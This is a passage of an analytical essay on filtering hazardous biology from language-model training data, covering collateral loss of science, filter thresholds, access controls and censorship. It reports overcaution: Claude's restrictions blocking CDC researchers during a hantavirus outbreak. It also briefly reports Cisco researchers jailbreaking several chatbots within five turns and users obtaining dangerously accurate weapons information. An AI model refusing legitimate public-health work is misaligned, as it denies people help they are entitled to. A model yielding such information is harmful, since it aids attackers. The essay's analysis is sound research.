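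This is a reasonable way to keep the test of wanted knowledge free of unwanted knowledge. But it means that any loss of knowledge about the subjects closest to the removed one goes uncounted. The paper's claim about side effects also covers only abilities unrelated to biology, so it does not show how well the filtered models would serve someone who teaches virology or counsels patients about inherited disease.

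The overall MMLU score does not make up for this. If each of the 57 subjects counts equally, a change of Δ_i points in subject i moves the total by

$$\Delta_{\text{MMLU}} = \frac{1}{57}\sum_{i=1}^{57} \Delta_i$$

If a model's virology score fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, its total would fall by 0.35 points, which is less than the difference between the two scores that O'Brien and colleagues give for their unfiltered model. In practice, RMU lowered Zephyr's total by one point while the model's virology score fell below chance.

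Small tests have a similar problem. MMLU has about 750 questions on school and college chemistry and biology. For a model that answers 40% of them correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{750}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

so a real loss of a point or two would be hard to detect without training several copies of each model. A model that scores 40% is also only 15 points above chance, and two lost points would be about an eighth of what it knew.

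Chen and colleagues may also have made their own test easier to pass. They ranked their classifiers partly by how well each one spared Claude's answers to MMLU questions on chemistry and biology, then measured the collateral loss with MMLU questions on the same subjects. A classifier that spares those answers is likely to spare the text that helps a model answer such questions, but it could still discard research papers, which are very different from exam answers.

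The main limitation is that a multiple-choice exam is a poor measure of scientific work. A researcher might want a model to compare methods, notice an anomaly in a table or remember an obscure result from 1998. The *Deep Ignorance* models could do little of this even without a filter, since the unfiltered one got fewer than half of MMLU's questions right. The small losses in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much ability a filter would remove from a model that scientists use every day. Larger models may well lose more, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size on the subjects the filter targeted, but it is unclear how far that gap extends into neighbouring subjects.

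### What a cautious filter throws away

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set their filters to remove too much, and the strong filter removed about one document in twelve. The team also published a small random sample of the documents that the weak filter dropped from the second phase of training, which gives a better idea of what was lost. It includes a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, an article on why the body rejects transplanted lungs and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. It also includes a report on oil prices that mentions COVID-19, an entry on a basketball tournament cancelled by the pandemic and a question about protecting software from copying.

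The last three are harmless mistakes, because the model can learn about oil and basketball elsewhere. The first four are more worrying, since they are ordinary medical science. The team found that most documents its filters removed in that phase came from a collection of academic papers and were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology.

How much neighbouring scientific knowledge a developer loses depends on the filter's threshold. In an example with invented numbers, a collection of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones and 20,000 harmless ones on neighbouring biology. A classifier gives each document a probability of being hazardous, and the developer removes every document above the threshold.

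| Threshold | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless biology documents removed | Extra harmless documents lost per extra hazardous one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 700 | 400 | |
| 0.1 | 900 | 2,000 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 980 | 7,000 | 63 |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 removes 200 more hazardous documents and 1,600 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.01 removes only 80 more hazardous documents but another 5,000 harmless ones. At 0.01, the filter removes less than 1% of the whole collection but 35% of the harmless biology. A developer who reported only the first figure would greatly understate the loss of harmless biology.

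To choose between these settings, the developer has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Let h be the harm from leaving one hazardous document in, v the value lost by removing one harmless document, and p the probability that a document is hazardous. Removing the document is worthwhile if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × v, which gives a threshold of

$$t = \frac{v}{v + h}$$

O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105. If its probabilities are accurate, that threshold is right for someone who thinks missing a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. They settled on a value that removed about 5% of the documents in the second phase, rather than deriving it from such a weighting, and they avoided much tuning so as not to fit the filter too closely to their test. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939, but the two thresholds can't be compared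 to judge which filter is more lenient, because Chen and colleagues do not say whether their harmfulness scores behave like probabilities.

The formula wrongly treats every harmless document as equally valuable. Many documents repeat the same facts, so removing the first few hundred loses little knowledge. If a filter removed 35% of the documents at random, a fact that appeared in five documents would still have a 99.5% chance of surviving in at least one. But filters do not remove documents at random. Papers on the same virus share vocabulary, so one list of words can remove all five.

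### When text is scarce

Both teams replaced the text they filtered out, either from a larger pool or by repeating documents, so their results leave out the harm from training on less text. This was sensible for an experiment because it isolates the effect of losing a subject. But a developer that already trains on nearly all the text it can find has no larger pool to draw on.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied that situation. Their subject was quality filters, which developers use to remove junk from web text, so their results bear on safety filters only indirectly. They defined the value of a dataset D as the best result anyone could get from it, whatever the computing cost:

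$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N))$$

Here 𝒜 is the training procedure, M the number of weights, N the number of training steps and ℓ the prediction error on test text. To estimate this minimum, they took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half the tokens and the strictest only 2.1%. They then trained models of many sizes on each version for increasing numbers of steps.

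Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with the words in random order. Most of these additions improved the 330-million-weight model after enough training, presumably because a scrambled page still shows which words occur together.

Mohri and colleagues used experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate how much compute a training run would need before it was best to train on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl. They arrived at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest pretraining runs. They cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. The 10³⁰ figure is a long extrapolation and assumes plain pretraining on web text. Mohri and colleagues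 say that filtering will still matter when compute is the bottleneck.

Safety filters discard much less text than quality filters, which remove between half and 98%. The strong *Deep Ignorance* filter discarded about 8% of the documents, and a filter with an ordinary threshold would have discarded less than 1%. Losing 1% of a large collection will never be a major loss. But the oil report and the basketball entry would be slightly more useful to a developer that is running out of text than they were to O'Brien and colleagues, and this favours methods that discard less. A token filter keeps most of the harmless text in a flagged document, and localization discards no text.

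Mohri and colleagues' results also suggest that filters may work less well for large models. If a large model can learn from pages with the words in random order, it can probably learn from the garbled, partial or badly translated copies of hazardous text that a filter is most likely to miss. Developers might then have to filter more broadly just as the text they discard becomes more valuable to them.

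### What the alternatives cost

A company that keeps its weights private can leave the knowledge in the model and control access to it instead. This can hinder science too. Anthropic says it is difficult to make classifiers and refusal training robust without making the model worse at harmless requests. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that restrictions on Claude interfered with the work of researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people catch from rodents.

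The same report says that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on them. It also says that after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking about poisons and biological weapons, and experts who later read some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate. Researchers at Cisco, a networking company, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation.

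These are second-hand accounts of single cases, and nobody has published how many legitimate biology requests the companies' safeguards block. Still, the CDC case shows an advantage of blocking over removal. The researchers knew the model had refused, so they could complain or use something else, and Anthropic could change the restriction without training a new model. Missing knowledge is harder to notice. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models about dry lips, one answered fluently that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A doctor would recognise the mistake, but a wrong answer about an unfamiliar virus might be harder to spot.

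Removal also leaves the same gap for virologists, students and attackers, whereas access controls can treat them differently, for instance by giving vetted laboratories a separate version. This is a strong argument for access controls at companies that can tell their users apart, but doing so is difficult. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A scientific career is the most obvious thing to check when vetting a biologist, but in this case it was not enough to show that a user could be trusted.

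Whether access controls harm science less than a filter depends on how often the controls block legitimate researchers. If they block one legitimate virologist in a hundred, they do much less harm than a filter that makes the model worse for all of them. If they block most virologists, or if researchers stop asking because they expect a refusal, the two harms are closer in size. Filtering also has the advantage that the model can still use material a researcher gives it. A CDC team with its own outbreak reports might get more help from a model with little knowledge of hantavirus than from a better one that refused to discuss it.

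None of this helps the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot control access to it. That developer can remove the knowledge, publish a model that has it, or publish nothing. Losing some virology knowledge may then be acceptable, because scientists who need it can use a private model.

### Who decides what is hazardous

The consultants and academics behind WMDP, and the biosecurity specialists who advise companies, have mostly defined what text biology filters remove. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any boundary leaves grey areas, and that they avoided the problem by adopting WMDP's. They still had to decide how to handle borderline text, and they instructed the model that labelled web documents to treat it as hazardous and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID. During a pandemic, a rule like that would remove some of the science that people most need.

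Developers already choose what their models read when they remove spam, pornography and duplicates, so leaving hazardous biology in is also a choice. But a quality filter is meant to make a model better at everything, while a hazard filter is meant to make it ignorant of a subject, which gives people who work on that subject a stronger claim to be consulted. Developers could publish the categories they remove, without the documents, so that outside virologists can challenge them.

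Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, raise a broader objection. They argue that the techniques for controlling AI models work equally well for any purpose, so whoever sets the purpose determines whether they protect people or silence them. Their argument about pretraining filters runs as follows:

1. A model cannot produce information that was absent from its training text, unless someone supplies it later.
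2. A filter can remove historical events or political views by the same means as weapons knowledge.
3. Governments can make developers use such filters, and some already do.
4. Research that improves filters therefore also improves a means of censorship.

The evidence for the third step comes from China. According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compile lists of sensitive keywords, such as words connected with subverting state power. The Communist Party's official newspaper has developed a collection of approved training text. The effects also reach Western models, which censor themselves more when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the available Simplified Chinese text has already been censored by the state.

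Ball and Hackemann do not want researchers to stop. They compare pretraining filters with later training and with controls on a finished model, and rate filters as the most expensive to misuse and the deepest in effect. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most would-be censors cannot use the method. This offers little protection against states, because a government only needs the power to direct a company that can afford the training.

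A better reply is that censors gain little from the biology research in particular. Chinese companies were using lists of forbidden words before *Deep Ignorance* was published. Research on classifiers helps censors more, because a classifier can remove a viewpoint that no list of words would catch, and Ball and Hackemann cite the work of Chen and colleagues as a sign that this is getting easier. But the weaknesses of filtering that trouble biosecurity researchers would also make censorship easier to undo. O'Brien and colleagues hope that suitable training text about weapons is hard to assemble, whereas text about a massacre that a government wants forgotten is easy to find in other countries. Anyone with a censored open-weight model could retrain it on that history for a small sum or paste in an article.

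Pasting in articles is less of a remedy for people who can only use a censored model through a company's website, because the company can screen what they paste. These people also cannot tell what is missing. Ball and Hackemann propose outside audits, competition between models from different developers and public education. Audits would also help with biology filters. If a developer says only that it applied "safety filtering", outsiders cannot check whether it removed instructions for weapons, a good part of virology or something unrelated to safety.
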